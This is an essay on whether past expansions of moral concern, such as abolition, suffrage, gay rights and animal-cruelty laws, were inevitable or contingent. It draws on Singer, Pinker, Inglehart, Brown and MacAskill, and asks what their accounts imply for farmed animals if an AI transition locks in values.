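# Was the widening of moral concern inevitable? What abolition, rights movements and animal protection suggest about animals after advanced AI

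## What it means for a moral change to be inevitable or contingent

Over about 250 years, governments outlawed slavery, extended the vote to nearly all adults and banned some kinds of cruelty to animals. Some scholars think wealth, security and better reasoning produced these changes, and would have done so sooner or later no matter who was alive. A well-known version is modernization theory, the view that economic development changes a society's values in a broadly predictable direction. Others, including the historian Christopher Leslie Brown and the philosopher William MacAskill, think the end of slavery depended on particular campaigners and chance events, and might not have happened.

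The dispute bears on how animals will fare after the AI transition, the period in which AI able to do most human intellectual work transforms the economy and politics. The transition could speed up moral change, but it could also cause lock-in, a state in which values or institutions become so stable that later change is very unlikely. *Moral circle expansion* (Anthis and Paez, 2021) puts the number of domestic animals at over 100 billion, mostly chickens and fish, so the outcome matters a good deal. The default view is that concern for animals will grow after the transition without special effort beforehand. Anyone who holds this view relies, knowingly or not, on some account of why concern grew in the past.

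### Whose interests count

The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person or society counts for their own sake. Anthis and Paez trace the modern use of the image to the historian William Lecky in 1869. The philosopher Peter Singer popularized it in 1981 with *The Expanding Circle*. In a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Moral circles*, Singer describes a circle that has broadened "from the family and tribe to the nation and race" and argues that it should keep growing until it includes everyone whose welfare our actions can affect.

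A circle is a rough picture of moral concern. As Convergence Analysis points out, people grant concern by degrees, and one person may care about every animal now alive but hardly at all about people born in 300 years, while another does the reverse. Moral circle expansion is therefore an increase either in the kinds of beings people care about or in the weight they give them, and it can show up in attitudes, behaviour or law. On Anthis and Paez's definition, the term doesn't imply approval, so two people can agree that a society's circle has grown and disagree about whether it should have.

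Attitudes, behaviour and law do not have to move together. A fairly typical American might tell a pollster that cruelty to animals is wrong and then buy a factory-farmed chicken. In Faunalytics' *Public Acceptability Of Standard U.S. Animal Agriculture Practices* (2025), a survey of US adults, 85% found battery cages for hens unacceptable, and a majority rejected every standard farming practice on the list. Yet 99% of the country's farmed animals live on factory farms. Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* reports surveys in which 45% to 49% of those with an opinion backed banning slaughterhouses, though only about 1% of Americans are vegetarian. Our typical American's moral circle includes chickens if we judge by attitudes but not if we judge by shopping. State law may match neither, since at least 37 states exempt "commonly accepted" farming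 practices from their cruelty statutes, according to Faunalytics.

In 2018, 61% of California voters backed a ban on selling eggs from caged hens, while cage-free eggs made up 14% of the eggs Californians ate. Vukina, Oh and Moschini (2025), in *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap*, think hypocrisy isn't needed to explain this difference. A shopper who pays extra for a cage-free carton spares only the hens that laid those eggs. A voter who backs a ban accepts the same extra cost, but the ban also spares the hens that lay everyone else's eggs. If the premium is *p* and *N* other people buy caged eggs, a person buys cage-free only if she values one carton's worth of relief for the hens at *p* or more, but she votes for the ban if she values it at *p*/(1 + *N*) or more. With a premium of one dollar and 999 other buyers, the threshold is a dollar for buying cage-free and a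 tenth of a cent for supporting the ban.

Not all the evidence supports the public-good explanation. In *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*, Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019) had people choose a snack with real money and then vote on which snacks to allow. *Experiment on the Divergence in Consumer and Voting Behavior*, an earlier write-up, reports that about 80% of those who chose a snack made with caged eggs then voted to ban such snacks. Vukina and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment found no support for the public-good explanation. It found some support for two others, that shoppers wrongly believe they already buy cage-free eggs and that voters follow what they think most people favor. A vote for a ban may therefore be weaker evidence of concern than it seems.

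People can also spare animals harm without caring more about them. Someone who gives up beef on a doctor's orders spares cattle without giving them any moral weight. Anyone who claims that moral progress was inevitable therefore has to specify whether they mean progress in attitudes, law or behaviour. California voters' attitudes to caging hens had shifted by 2008, when 63% of them passed an earlier cage measure, but the stricter law took effect only on 1 January 2022. Many shoppers changed what they bought when shops left them no choice.

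### Timing, form and outcome

A change is contingent if it could easily have failed to happen had particular people or events been different. Ben-Menahem (1997), in *Historical contingency*, treats contingency as a matter of degree, with an outcome being more contingent the more sensitive it is to its starting conditions. At the other end of the scale, a change is inevitable if all or most of the paths open at some earlier date lead to it (*Contingentism and Inevitabilism in History of Science*). Neither idea depends on whether the universe is deterministic, since even in a deterministic universe a puff of air could change which valley a ball balanced on a ridge rolls into.

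A reform can be contingent in timing, meaning that it would have come eventually but might have come earlier or later than it did. It can be contingent in form, meaning that it might have come in a different way. For example, Britain compensated its slave owners, while the United States ended slavery after a civil war and paid most owners nothing, but either country might have done it the other way. A reform can also be contingent in outcome, meaning that it might never have come.

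Much of the disagreement about MacAskill's thesis is over which of these he has shown. *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future* (Plant, 2023) reviews the book in which he argues for it. Plant finds it hard to believe that slavery would have lasted forever without abolitionism, the organized movement that sought the legal abolition of the slave trade and slavery. If the early abolitionists brought the end of slavery forward by 300 years, Plant writes, that would be magnificent, but it would not be evidence that anyone can shape the world a million years from now.

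*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) defines contingency as Δ*T*/*T*, where *T* is how long a state of affairs lasts, given some event, and Δ*T* is the part of that time due to the event. Contingency multiplied by *T* and by the average value of each extra year gives the total difference the event made. Suppose freedom from slavery lasts a million years, which is a very bold assumption. If the abolitionists brought it forward by 300 years, its contingency is 300/1,000,000, or 0.0003. If it would never have come without them, its contingency is 1. The paper calls *T* itself persistence. In the stricter sense that matters for judging a campaign, persistence is how long a decision keeps making a difference to what is in force, which is 300 years in the first case and a million in the second.

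Uncertainty changes the picture more than one might expect. Say there was a one-in-ten chance that slavery would have continued indefinitely without the abolitionists, and a delay of only 50 years otherwise. The expected gain is 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 0.9 × 50, or 100,045 years, and contingency comes out at about 0.1. Nearly all of it comes from the one-in-ten chance. So on these assumptions Plant's objection needs more than the likelihood that abolition was on its way. It needs near certainty, which is a lot to ask of history. (Form drops out of this fraction, which counts only years. MacAskill and colleagues also sketch a variant that compares value instead of time, and a better or worse form of abolition would register there.)

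Even if we knew exactly who did what, it would be hard to tell whether a reform would have happened without them, because reforms often have more causes than they need. In overdetermination, several causes operate and each would have been enough alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example of a victim whom several assassins shoot at the same moment, and who would still have died if any one of them hadn't fired. In pre-emption, one cause produces the effect before a backup that would also have produced it can act. For example, an assassin kills a dictator, and a second assassin, who would have killed him that day, holds his fire because he sees her pull the trigger. Similarly, it may be that campaigners ended the British slave trade, as Anthis and Paez think the evidence suggests, and that slave revolts or economic change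 would otherwise have ended it a generation later. Much of the evidence that campaigners ended the trade doesn't show whether it would have ended without them.

### How historians test such claims

Nobody can rerun the eighteenth century without William Wilberforce, the abolitionists' leader in Parliament. Historians fall back on substitutes.

One way to judge whether a moral change was inevitable is to look for independent occurrences. If societies with little contact make the same change, no single person or event can have been necessary for it. Farming meets this test, since people took it up separately in several parts of the world. *How fragile was history?* (Lewis 2018) suggests that inventions do too, because which scientists are born, and when, slightly shifts the date of a discovery but seldom decides whether it happens. Plant extends this argument to rights movements, where many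 people seem to have had the same ideas at around the same time. If Singer had not written *Animal Liberation* in 1975, someone else might well have thought of its ideas. However, countries that copied one another are not independent, so ten of them count as closer to one case than to ten. After 1807, British diplomats and warships pressed other states to give up the slave trade, and feminists read one another's work across borders.

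Historians can also find evidence in near misses, moments when a reform almost failed or almost succeeded earlier, by asking how small a change would have changed the outcome. In *The Possibilities of History*, Nolan treats this as ordinary historical work, since explaining why world war broke out in 1914 means asking why it did not break out in 1911, when a crisis over Morocco might have started one. The exercise also counters hindsight bias, the habit of seeing whatever happened as bound to happen. Nolan cites experiments in which people who thought through earlier turning points judged the outcome less inevitable.

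But showing that a reform nearly failed in one year doesn't show that it would have failed for the next fifty. If Parliament had rejected the 1807 bill, it could have passed another in 1817. Guesses about longer periods are even less reliable. Nolan doubts that there is even a fact about who would have been US president in 1990 had Abraham Lincoln survived, because equally plausible histories have different presidents. Plausible histories may still have other outcomes in common. The two camps dispute whether slavery is illegal by 1990 in all the plausible histories without an abolitionist movement.

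Another method is comparison. Diamond and Robinson's 2010 collection *Natural Experiments of History* contains studies of places that are alike in most respects but differ in the one of interest, such as Haiti and the Dominican Republic, which share an island. Such a comparison is a natural experiment in the strict sense when something unrelated to the outcome determines which place gets which treatment, as when an invading army imposes new laws on one province but never reaches the next.

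Such studies can mislead. Frankema (2013), reviewing the collection *Natural Experiments of History*, discusses Nathan Nunn's finding that the African countries that lost the most people to the slave trades were the poorest in 2000. Frankema and a co-author reran the analysis with incomes from earlier decades and found no negative effect up to 1970. An effect of centuries-old trades that appears only after 1980 needs further explanation. Moral change is even harder to study this way, because abolitionists were not distributed randomly across countries. They appeared where people could hold meetings and print pamphlets, and those places also differed from others in many other ways.

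*Contingency and History* (Sterelny 2022) identifies command-and-control institutions as one important source of contingency, and processes that run through a whole population under stable institutions as one source of robustness. A decree or a close parliamentary vote would be an example of the first, and a slow shift in what millions of households find acceptable would be an example of the second. If this is right, laws should be more fragile than the attitudes around them.

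### The record

Any account of why the moral circle grew has to fit at least these dates.

- **Slavery:** Britain outlaws the slave trade in 1807 and votes in 1833 to end slavery in most of its empire. The United States abolishes slavery in 1865, and Brazil in 1888.
- **The franchise:** Britain widens the male vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and extends it to almost all men in 1918.
- **Women's votes:** New Zealand in 1893, the United States in 1920, Britain on equal terms with men in 1928, Switzerland at federal level in 1971.
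- **Gay rights:** England and Wales partly decriminalize sex between men in 1967. The Netherlands opens marriage to same-sex couples in 2001, and the United States does so nationwide in 2015.
- **Animal cruelty:** Britain passes an act against the cruel treatment of cattle, horses and sheep in 1822.
- **Farm cages:** the European Union's ban on conventional hen cages takes effect at the start of 2012, as Bovay and Sumner (2013) record. California votes against cages in 2008 and 2018.

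### From the record to animals after AI

The argument for doing something about animals before an AI transition goes roughly like this:

1. Past expansions of the moral circle were contingent.
2. Animals resemble the past cases in the relevant way.
3. An AI transition may fix values in place, or end the chance to change them.
4. Something done beforehand would last through the transition.
5. So people who want animals to count should act before the transition, and should not trust the default view.

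Someone can grant that every past expansion was contingent and still reject the conclusion. Enslaved people rebelled and women marched for their own rights, but animals can't campaign for themselves. Reform for animals may therefore depend more on human campaigners, or those campaigners may achieve little whatever they do. If values can still change after the transition to advanced AI, the work can wait, and people may have better tools for it by then. Early gains also may not last. Anthis and Paez mention an objection from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argued in 2013 that values shift as people reflect, and that advocates of rival values may be playing a zero-sum game. Finally, if only the timing of past reforms was contingent, their history gives no reason to fear that animals will be left out permanently, unless there is a deadline for including them.

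Lock-in would set a deadline for moral change, which is a problem for the default view even if concern for animals is certain to win eventually. Moral change can be slow. Brazil abolished slavery 81 years after Britain outlawed the trade, Swiss women got a national vote 78 years after New Zealanders, and the European cage ban came 190 years after the British cattle act. Imagine that full legal protection for animals would arrive in 150 years without a campaign, and in 30 years with one. Over a million years with no lock-in, the campaign's contingency is about 0.0001. If values are locked in 40 years from now, the protection never comes without the campaign, and the campaign's contingency is 1. An AI transition might also compress those 150 years of moral change into ten, and the outcome would then depend on whether the change or the lock-in came first.

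## The view that wealth, security and reasoning widen moral concern

The default view doesn't depend on campaigners if some force widens moral concern over time no matter who is alive. Scholars have proposed several such forces. People tend to group them together as progress, but they work differently, and one that helped free slaves or win women the vote may do very little for chickens.

### Giving reasons

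Singer (1981) gives the philosophical version of this view in *The Expanding Circle*. He imagines a band of early humans who already help their kin and return favors, as some other animals do, and who have learned to talk. A dog can growl at one stranger and wag her tail at another without explaining herself, but a woman who takes nuts that someone else gathered, and won't let anyone take hers, will have to say why the cases differ. "Because it benefits me" won't persuade the others, so she needs a reason that the whole group could accept. A warrior might say that his prowess entitles him to a bigger share. Even if he says this only because he is a warrior, he has committed himself to giving as much to anyone who fights as well, and to taking less when he gets old and slow.

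Singer thinks a commitment like this is hard to limit to one's own society. Once someone accepts that her interests don't count for more merely because they are hers, others can ask why her society's interests should count for more than another's. If her only answer is that it is her society, she is relying on the kind of reason she has already rejected. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator that people may board intending to go only a few meters, then find hard to leave before the top. The same question arises about race and then about species, which he considers an equally arbitrary place to stop. He would stop at sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure or pain, because nothing anyone does can matter to a tree. He is unsure whether oysters are sentient. He asks for equal weight only for similar interests, above all the interest in avoiding pain, so a mouse need not get the same treatment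 as a human.

Singer concedes that the timing of moral progress depends heavily on chance. He calls the history of when questioners like Socrates appear, and whether they succeed, "a chronicle of accidents". But he thinks that if people keep reasoning, "progress in the long run is not accidental". On this view, moral progress would eventually happen, provided that nothing suppresses the people who do the reasoning.

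One of his historical examples is the law of inheritance. Many European states once confiscated foreigners' property when they died. France's National Assembly abolished this rule in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood. The Code Napoléon soon limited inheritance rights to foreigners whose own countries gave French citizens the same rights, and France dropped that limit in 1819. England kept its restrictions until 1870. The ideal did recover from a setback here, but states also had commercial reasons to let foreigners inherit, so the example doesn't show whether reasoning or self-interest drove the change.

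Singer also notes that teachers in distant places reached nearly the same rule. Confucius, Rabbi Hillel and the Indian epic the *Mahabharata* all tell people not to do to others what they would hate to suffer themselves. This is fairly good evidence for his view, since ancient China and ancient Judea had little contact. But believers in the rule also accepted slavery. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown told the careers organization 80,000 Hours in an interview that Christian theologians repeatedly defended slavery over a millennium and a half. The rule is also worded in terms of neighbors and other men rather than animals. Jains and Buddhists taught people not to harm animals more than 2,000 years ago, without modern wealth or schooling, and most of the world did not follow them.

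Psychologists disagree about how much reasoning contributes to moral judgment. In a 2011 afterword, Singer discusses Jonathan Haidt, who told people about a brother and sister who sleep together once, secretly and with every precaution. Most called it wrong and didn't change their minds even after they ran out of reasons. Haidt concludes that moral reasoning mostly comes after the judgment. Paul Bloom is more hopeful about reasoning. He notes that three-month-old babies prefer faces of the race they know best, yet people almost everywhere now reject the racial discrimination of apartheid. Both could be right if reasoning has little effect on most everyday judgments but changes moral views over the longer run.

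Even people who accept an argument may not act on it. Singer notes that 94% of people in Britain did not give blood, though many of them reasoned well. He expects discomfort with inconsistency to motivate people to act, but grants that they can also relieve it by adopting a convenient belief or losing interest in the subject. Quillette's *Animal Liberation Later* (2023) discusses the writer Richard Hanania, who does neither. He concedes that vegans have "won the argument" but eats meat because he likes the taste and wants to stay fit.

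If Singer's mechanism is right, people in a richer and better-informed world will increasingly agree that animals' suffering counts, but will take a long time to act on that belief where it means giving up something they enjoy. Thirty years after the book, in Project Syndicate's *Are humans getting better*, he listed non-human animals as the latest beings to receive people's moral consideration. That seems generous judging by people's behaviour, since the number of animals slaughtered each year has risen from about 15 billion in 1975 to some 77 billion, according to Quillette.

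### Literacy, trade and the state

The psychologist Steven Pinker applied a similar idea to historical data in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). He notes that European homicide fell from about 40 per 100,000 people a year in the fourteenth century to 1.3 at the end of the twentieth, and that most of the world gave up slavery, blood sports and the burning of heretics. *Swords into Syllogisms*, a review of the book in The New Atlantis, lists the external causes he proposes as the state, commerce, "feminization", cosmopolitanism and the "escalator of reason".

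Pinker describes a state that punishes aggressors impartially as a referee. Each side has less reason to strike first, so each can be less wary of the other. Trade gives people a reason to keep strangers alive. These incentives work between parties who can hurt or pay one another. A hen can do neither, and the egg trade gives her owner a reason to keep her alive, but only while she lays.

Cosmopolitanism looks more promising for animals. In a passage that Davis (2016) quotes in *The Rights Revolutions*, Pinker bets that the main outside cause of the rights movements was technology that made ideas and people more mobile. He includes jets, television and the internet, as well as books, since American publishers put out almost five times as many titles a year in 2000 as in 1960. Reading and travel help people see things from someone else's position. But Pinker also calls empathy fickle, because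 cuteness, kinship and similarity trigger it and competition can shut it off. More empathy should help dogs more than pigs and pigs more than fish, but most domestic animals are chickens and fish.

Pinker suspects that reason has mattered most over the long run. He argues that anyone who says "It's bad for you to hurt me" must also accept "It's bad for me to hurt you", because there is no logical difference between "me" and "you". He says this holds only if the reasoners care about their own well-being and belong to a community of reasoners who can affect one another and follow one another's arguments. Pigs care about their own well-being but don't belong to such a community. People can still ask each other what they owe to pigs, as Singer does, but pigs can't retaliate if people decide they owe them nothing.

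As evidence that people are reasoning better, Pinker cites the philosopher James Flynn, who found that IQ scores rose throughout the twentieth century, mainly on questions that test abstract thinking. A typical person of 1910 would score 70 by present norms. Pinker adds that, other things equal, people who reason better commit fewer violent crimes, cooperate more in experimental games and are less racist and sexist, though these findings cover only how people treat each other, not how they treat animals.

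He also expects the callous treatment of farm animals to keep declining, along with capital punishment and the beating of schoolchildren, because lawmakers can end such things "by the stroke of a pen" and humanitarian feeling will continue to influence elites (quoted in the Harvard Gazette, 2011). He therefore expects change to come through law, which could happen well before shoppers change their habits. In the book he is more guarded, leaving open whether people in the next century will see meat eating as we see slavery and naming the appetite for meat as an obstacle.

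Quartz's *Our treatment of animals is stalling human progress* argues that factory farming undercuts Pinker's upward trend if we count welfare today, but that attitudes matter more because they drive what happens next. It cites a 2015 Gallup poll in which 32% of respondents said animals deserve exactly the same rights as people to be free from harm and exploitation, though presumably few of them were vegetarians.

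A government can protect animals while it murders people. Stallwood (2011), in *Steven Pinker's Better Angels of Our Nature*, quotes Pinker's passage on Nazi animal law, which required restaurants to anesthetize fish and to kill lobsters swiftly before cooking them. Stallwood disputes that Hitler was a vegetarian or that his regime started the animal rights movement, but not that these laws existed. Convergence Analysis suggests why concern may widen unevenly. It lists some twenty features that may affect whom people care about, including intelligence, cuteness, blameworthiness and whether people eat the creature. Concern can grow along one of these dimensions while shrinking along another. The same piece cites some evidence that the dimensions tend to change together, so a general widening might still help animals somewhat.

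### Growing up secure

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel offer the best-measured version of the view in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005). Their modernization theory starts from existential security, the sense that one can take survival for granted. People who grow up without it highly value order, conformity and the strength of their own group, while those who grow up with it can care more about choosing how to live and about others' freedom to choose. Since people form their basic values when young and mostly keep them, a society's values change largely as secure generations replace insecure ones.

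Welzel calls the resulting outlook emancipative values. The data come from the World Values Survey, whose researchers have interviewed national samples, usually of a thousand people or more, in about 100 countries since 1981. His index runs from 0 to 1 and combines twelve answers:

- Three concern what children should learn, with independence and imagination scoring high and obedience low.
- Three concern women's equality in jobs, politics and education.
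- Three concern whether divorce, abortion and homosexuality are acceptable.
- Three concern free speech and whether ordinary people should have more say in decisions.

Across countries, values vary strongly with national income. In a study of 65 societies, Inglehart and Wayne Baker (2000) found that two axes accounted for about 70% of the differences between countries on the questions they chose. One runs from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. Every society with a national income above $15,000 a head scored fairly high on both, and every society below $2,000 scored low on both. But even after they allowed for income, values still differed according to whether a society had a Protestant, Catholic, Confucian or communist past. Development seems to have moved countries' values in similar directions from different starting points, without making them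 the same.

Inglehart's evidence on generations goes back further, to surveys of six West European countries around 1970. He compared "materialists", who put order and stable prices first, with "postmaterialists", who put free speech and a say in government first. Materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by about four to one overall and by more than ten to one among people over 65, while the youngest adults were split roughly evenly. The young of 1970 largely kept their values as they aged, so the gap between age groups did not simply reflect people growing more materialist with age. By about 2000 the two groups were close to equal in the population as a whole.

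Some changes have been too fast for generational replacement alone to explain. Quillette reports that 27% of Americans thought the law should recognize same-sex marriages in 1997, and that over two-thirds agreed within a couple of decades. If a third of adults had been replaced in that time, with 10% support among those who died and 80% among the newcomers, support would have risen by about 23 points. It rose by about 40, so a lot of people changed their minds as adults. Inglehart later argued that norms about gender and sexuality can pass a tipping point, after which the wish to fit in speeds up change instead of slowing it.

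The theory predicts little directly about animals, because none of Welzel's twelve questions is about them. A person could score the maximum of 1 and still think that what others eat is their own business, which is arguably the more natural reading of a value system built on personal choice. The theory does predict that people will have more time and money to spare for causes like animal welfare, but they will also have more money to spend on meat.

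### Rich societies that used wealth to dominate

When Rob Wiblin interviewed Brown for 80,000 Hours, he asked whether Brown gave any weight to the World Values Survey argument. "Not at all," Brown replied. The wealthiest nations of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery. Rome was probably the wealthiest society of its world and perhaps the largest slaveholding society up to that time. Britain, France and Germany were extraordinarily rich around 1900, when they ruled much of Africa and Asia by force. Brown allows that wealth may sometimes have fostered compassion, but he thinks a general law that it does so is wishful thinking.

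I take these cases to refute the claim that wealth by itself makes societies kinder, but they do less damage to Inglehart and Welzel.

Their theory is about whether ordinary people grow up secure, and most Romans and most eighteenth-century Britons did not. But if only mass security counts, nearly all the relevant evidence comes from the decades since 1945, a short period in which many other things changed too.

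Wiblin also made an argument that bears more closely on animals, that as countries grow richer, people seem to put more weight on harm and fairness and less on authority, loyalty and sanctity. Brown agreed that people in Britain and America turned against bloody punishments in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, but he questioned whether this change came before the campaigns against slavery. The Royal Navy could whip a sailor 70 or 80 times, and Brown thinks the revulsion against whipping slaves helped turn people against whipping sailors, so the campaigns may have produced some of the squeamishness that others use to explain them.

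When pressed for the best economic argument, Brown pointed to the middle classes, though he still finds this too crude. Many opponents of slavery were rich enough to take part in politics but not to own slaves, and some resented those who did. The argument is discouraging for animals, because almost everyone in a rich country buys meat, eggs or milk, and growth adds to the number of people who do.

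### Safety that can end

A theory from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell fits Brown's cases better. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), they argue that humans evolved a flexible response to outsiders. For our ancestors, strangers could bring infection, competition for food or a raid. People tend to develop an exclusive morality that favors their own group when they detect such threats, but a more inclusive morality can develop where disease, hunger and hostile rivals are rare. Buchanan compares this flexibility to that of a water flea that grows a protective helmet only when it detects chemical traces of predators.

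On this theory, safety makes it possible for moral concern to widen, but people still need institutions, arguments and movements to widen it. Concern can shrink again if threats return, or if propagandists persuade people that they have. Germany after the Depression fits this well, with Nazi propaganda that described Jews as vermin and disease. So does Inglehart and Baker's finding that much of the former Soviet Union moved back toward survival values when its economies collapsed. The theory's weakness is that it can fit almost any reversal if perceived threats count, unless someone measures the perception separately from the hostility it is supposed to explain.

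Buchanan and Powell regard growing concern for animals as one of the facts a theory of moral progress has to explain. On their view, a safer world should allow this concern to grow. But people keep hens in cages to make eggs cheap, not because they fear the hens, and greater safety doesn't remove that economic motive. Fear can still make things worse for animals. In 2020, when a mutated coronavirus spread on Danish mink farms, the government ordered the killing of every farmed mink in the country, more than 15 million animals.

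### Many societies, or one

The philosopher Michael Huemer draws a bolder conclusion from the same history, that there are moral truths. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics* (2016), he argues that societies with very different traditions have moved toward liberal values, by which he means the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity and opposition to gratuitous violence. They turned against slavery, torture, conquest and the subjection of women. Huemer thinks it would be a strange coincidence if separate local causes had produced changes that fit together. A better explanation, in his view, is that a few people see past their biases to the moral truths before others do, and gradually bring everyone else closer to them.

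One can accept that moral views have converged without accepting that moral truths explain it. Jeroen Hopster (2020), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, offers other shared causes, including similar technology and economies, lessons from past disasters, and the kind of consistency reasoning that Singer describes. Which explanation is right may not matter much for the default view, as long as the cause still operates and applies to animals.

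If Huemer is right, and if animals' pain matters as much as Singer thinks, societies should eventually recognize that it does, though most slowly where bias is strongest. In an exchange on Econlib, Huemer says that status quo bias, social proof, self-interest and cognitive dissonance distort people's attitudes to animals. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test. If agreement counts as evidence of truth while disagreement is put down to bias, a century of worsening treatment of animals would count for little against the theory.

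Both Huemer's argument and the survey evidence also face what anthropologists call Galton's problem, which is that countries that copied one another are not independent cases. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how much this matters. If shared influences give *n* societies an average correlation of *r*, the societies carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Sixty-five societies would therefore count as about nine if *r* were 0.1, and about two if it were 0.5. Nobody knows the value of *r* for moral change, but it is unlikely to be tiny after two centuries of empire, trade and mass media.

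Wiblin makes the same point less formally to 80,000 Hours, saying that people on one planet, with a common culture, chose to use their wealth this way and might have chosen otherwise. The movements were also not independent of each other. Brown thinks the campaign against slavery made a women's rights movement far more likely, and that the American civil rights movement did something similar for gay rights. Their victories may therefore reflect one unusual beginning rather than a force that would have produced each of them separately.

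Wiblin suggests a test that uses only the history we have. If abolition shared a common cause with other moral changes, movements on related moral questions should have arisen independently and succeeded too. If many of those changes never came, abolitionists may just have been lucky. For animals the result is mixed. Concern for them did arise alongside the other movements, and the British Parliament protected cattle from cruel treatment eleven years before it voted to end slavery. But animal protection has been less successful. No country's law permits slavery today, while most American states exempt common farming practices from their cruelty laws.

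## The view that reforms depended on particular people and events

People had been uneasy about slavery for thousands of years before Britons began to campaign against the slave trade in the 1780s. In *Moral Capital*, Brown (2006) asks why they began then. He rejects explanations based on economic forces or the growing humanitarianism of the middle classes, and emphasizes instead the loss of the American colonies and what a few people did afterwards. If he is right, the campaign depended in large part on a political crisis that began as a dispute over taxes.

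### Disapproving and doing nothing

Brown doesn't think it takes much insight to see that slavery is wrong. He told 80,000 Hours that people who defend a practice have probably heard someone question it, and that ancient writers defended slavery at length. Aristotle held that some people were slaves by nature. Some Stoics said that slavery bound the body but not the spirit. Roman lawyers thought slavery contrary to nature but accepted it as a custom among nations.

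Before the eighteenth century, critics usually objected to the enslavement of particular groups rather than slavery itself. The friar Bartolomé de las Casas challenged the Spanish crown's right to enslave the people it had conquered in the Americas. Islamic law forbade Muslims to enslave other Muslims, and Christians in western Europe didn't enslave other Christians, but both enslaved outsiders. Being enslaved didn't always turn people against slavery. Brown mentions some West African princes who were slave traders when other traders captured them and shipped them to the Americas. They eventually got home by way of England and went back to trading slaves.

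Brown's explanation is that people seldom act on their convictions when doing so requires sacrifice or is inconvenient. He gives the example of walking past homeless people lying on warm grates in New York, thinking that perhaps he should do something, and then thinking about lunch. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, he says the gap between holding a view and acting on it is much wider than earlier historians tended to assume. They expected Britons to organize once they understood how cruel slavery was. Brown considers inaction normal and treats movements as unusual events that need explaining.

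Here Brown disagrees with Singer, who expects reasoning to lead people further than they intended. Europeans had talked about natural rights for hundreds of years, and Brown sees no sign that the idea was leading them toward abolition.

### Quakers who gave up their slaves

The Quakers, or Society of Friends, were the first community to question slaveholding consistently. They were pacifist Protestants with no priesthood and no fixed creed. They owned and traded slaves as their neighbors did, but from the 1680s some of them argued that slavery required violence, which Quakers had renounced, and produced wealth and pride, which they distrusted. Clergy in most churches could have silenced these dissenters, but among Quakers anyone could speak. By the 1760s and 1770s the dissenters were winning, and members who insisted on keeping slaves had to leave.

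Brown thinks location mattered as well as doctrine. In the northern colonies, enslaved people usually made up 5% or 10% of the population and never more than 20%, and they did the same kinds of work as poor whites. Quakers there saw slavery around them but could give it up without overturning their society. Barbados also had many Quakers, but its economy depended on sugar and slavery, and the few Quakers who objected to it had no success.

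At first Quakers wanted to purify their own community. When American Quakers told London's Quakers what they had decided, the Londoners approved, which was easy because hardly anyone in England owned slaves. But when the Americans then asked them to lobby Parliament, the Londoners refused. Meanwhile the slave trade was growing fast.

### Britons and Americans blame each other

The American Revolution brought slavery into general politics. Colonists who objected to Parliament's taxes had a weak case if they relied on the rights of Britons, because Parliament was sovereign under the British constitution, so they appealed to natural rights instead. Anthony Benezet, a Quaker in Philadelphia who sent antislavery pamphlets throughout the colonies and England, asked about the natural rights of the people the colonists owned. British writers took up the same point because it made the rebels look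 like hypocrites. Americans answered that British ships had brought the slaves.

Hardly any of these writers wanted to free anyone. But they all treated slavery as somebody's fault rather than just how the world worked. If owning slaves reflected badly on a person's character, people could show their virtue by opposing slavery. In 1772, the court in the Somerset case had also ruled that slaveholders could not ship slaves out of England, which helped Britons think of slavery as something Americans did.

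After Britain lost the American Revolutionary War, its elite wondered for a few years what had gone wrong with the empire, and some wanted proof of its moral worth. That proof is the "moral capital" of Brown's title. He told Asterisk that the Revolution created the conditions that made the antislavery movement possible but didn't cause it.

### Clarkson and the committee

Several groups then found that abolition served purposes they already had. In the Revolution 250 Podcast's *Moral Capital*, Brown describes Evangelicals who wanted to convert enslaved Africans and correctly believed that slaveholders were obstructing them. Quakers wanted to protect their identity as a group. Thomas Clarkson, who was 23 or 24 when the movement began, wanted to make a name for himself. Brown thinks every abolitionist except Benezet had another purpose that mattered to them at least as much as ending slavery.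 He doesn't consider them insincere, and he doubts anyone without a high opinion of himself would try to lead a movement.

Brown finds it harder to explain the campaign without Clarkson than without anyone else. Clarkson was the first to think that there should be a national public campaign against the slave trade. A small group founded a committee in London in 1787, and he worked on almost nothing else until Parliament abolished the trade 20 years later. Abolitionists circulated a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* with 454 people packed into its hold, which made the public look at conditions it already knew about. Local groups sent Parliament huge numbers of petitions, and some people boycotted slave-grown sugar, as Wyman-McCarthy recounts in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*. But someone in Nottingham could sign a petition without giving up anything, since nearly all the cost would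 fall on people overseas.

Public support was not enough to move Parliament. The slave trade ended after William Pitt, the prime minister, died in 1806 and a ministry that lasted only about a year brought several old opponents of the trade into office together. Parliament voted for emancipation in 1833, after electoral reform had weakened the slaveholders' allies. Neither change of government had much to do with slavery. But an antislavery lobby was active for nearly 50 years and ready to use such openings. Wiblin suggested that this made its eventual success seem less contingent, and Brown agreed. Brown finds the start of the movement the most unlikely part.

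Napoleon's defeat in 1815 left Britain strong enough to press other governments to follow its lead. Brown told Asterisk that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force. His argument doesn't need so strong a claim, and the claim is hard to reconcile with Haiti, where enslaved people overthrew slavery before Britain had abolished even its slave trade.

### How unlikely was it?

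Brown's claims vary in strength. In *Moral Capital* he called the abolition movement's origins "deeply contingent". He told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were "not only not inevitable, but they were actually very unlikely". But when Asterisk asked about the spread of abolition and today's consensus against slavery, he replied, "I'm not saying that it was unlikely or highly contingent." He objected only to treating them as a natural part of modernization.

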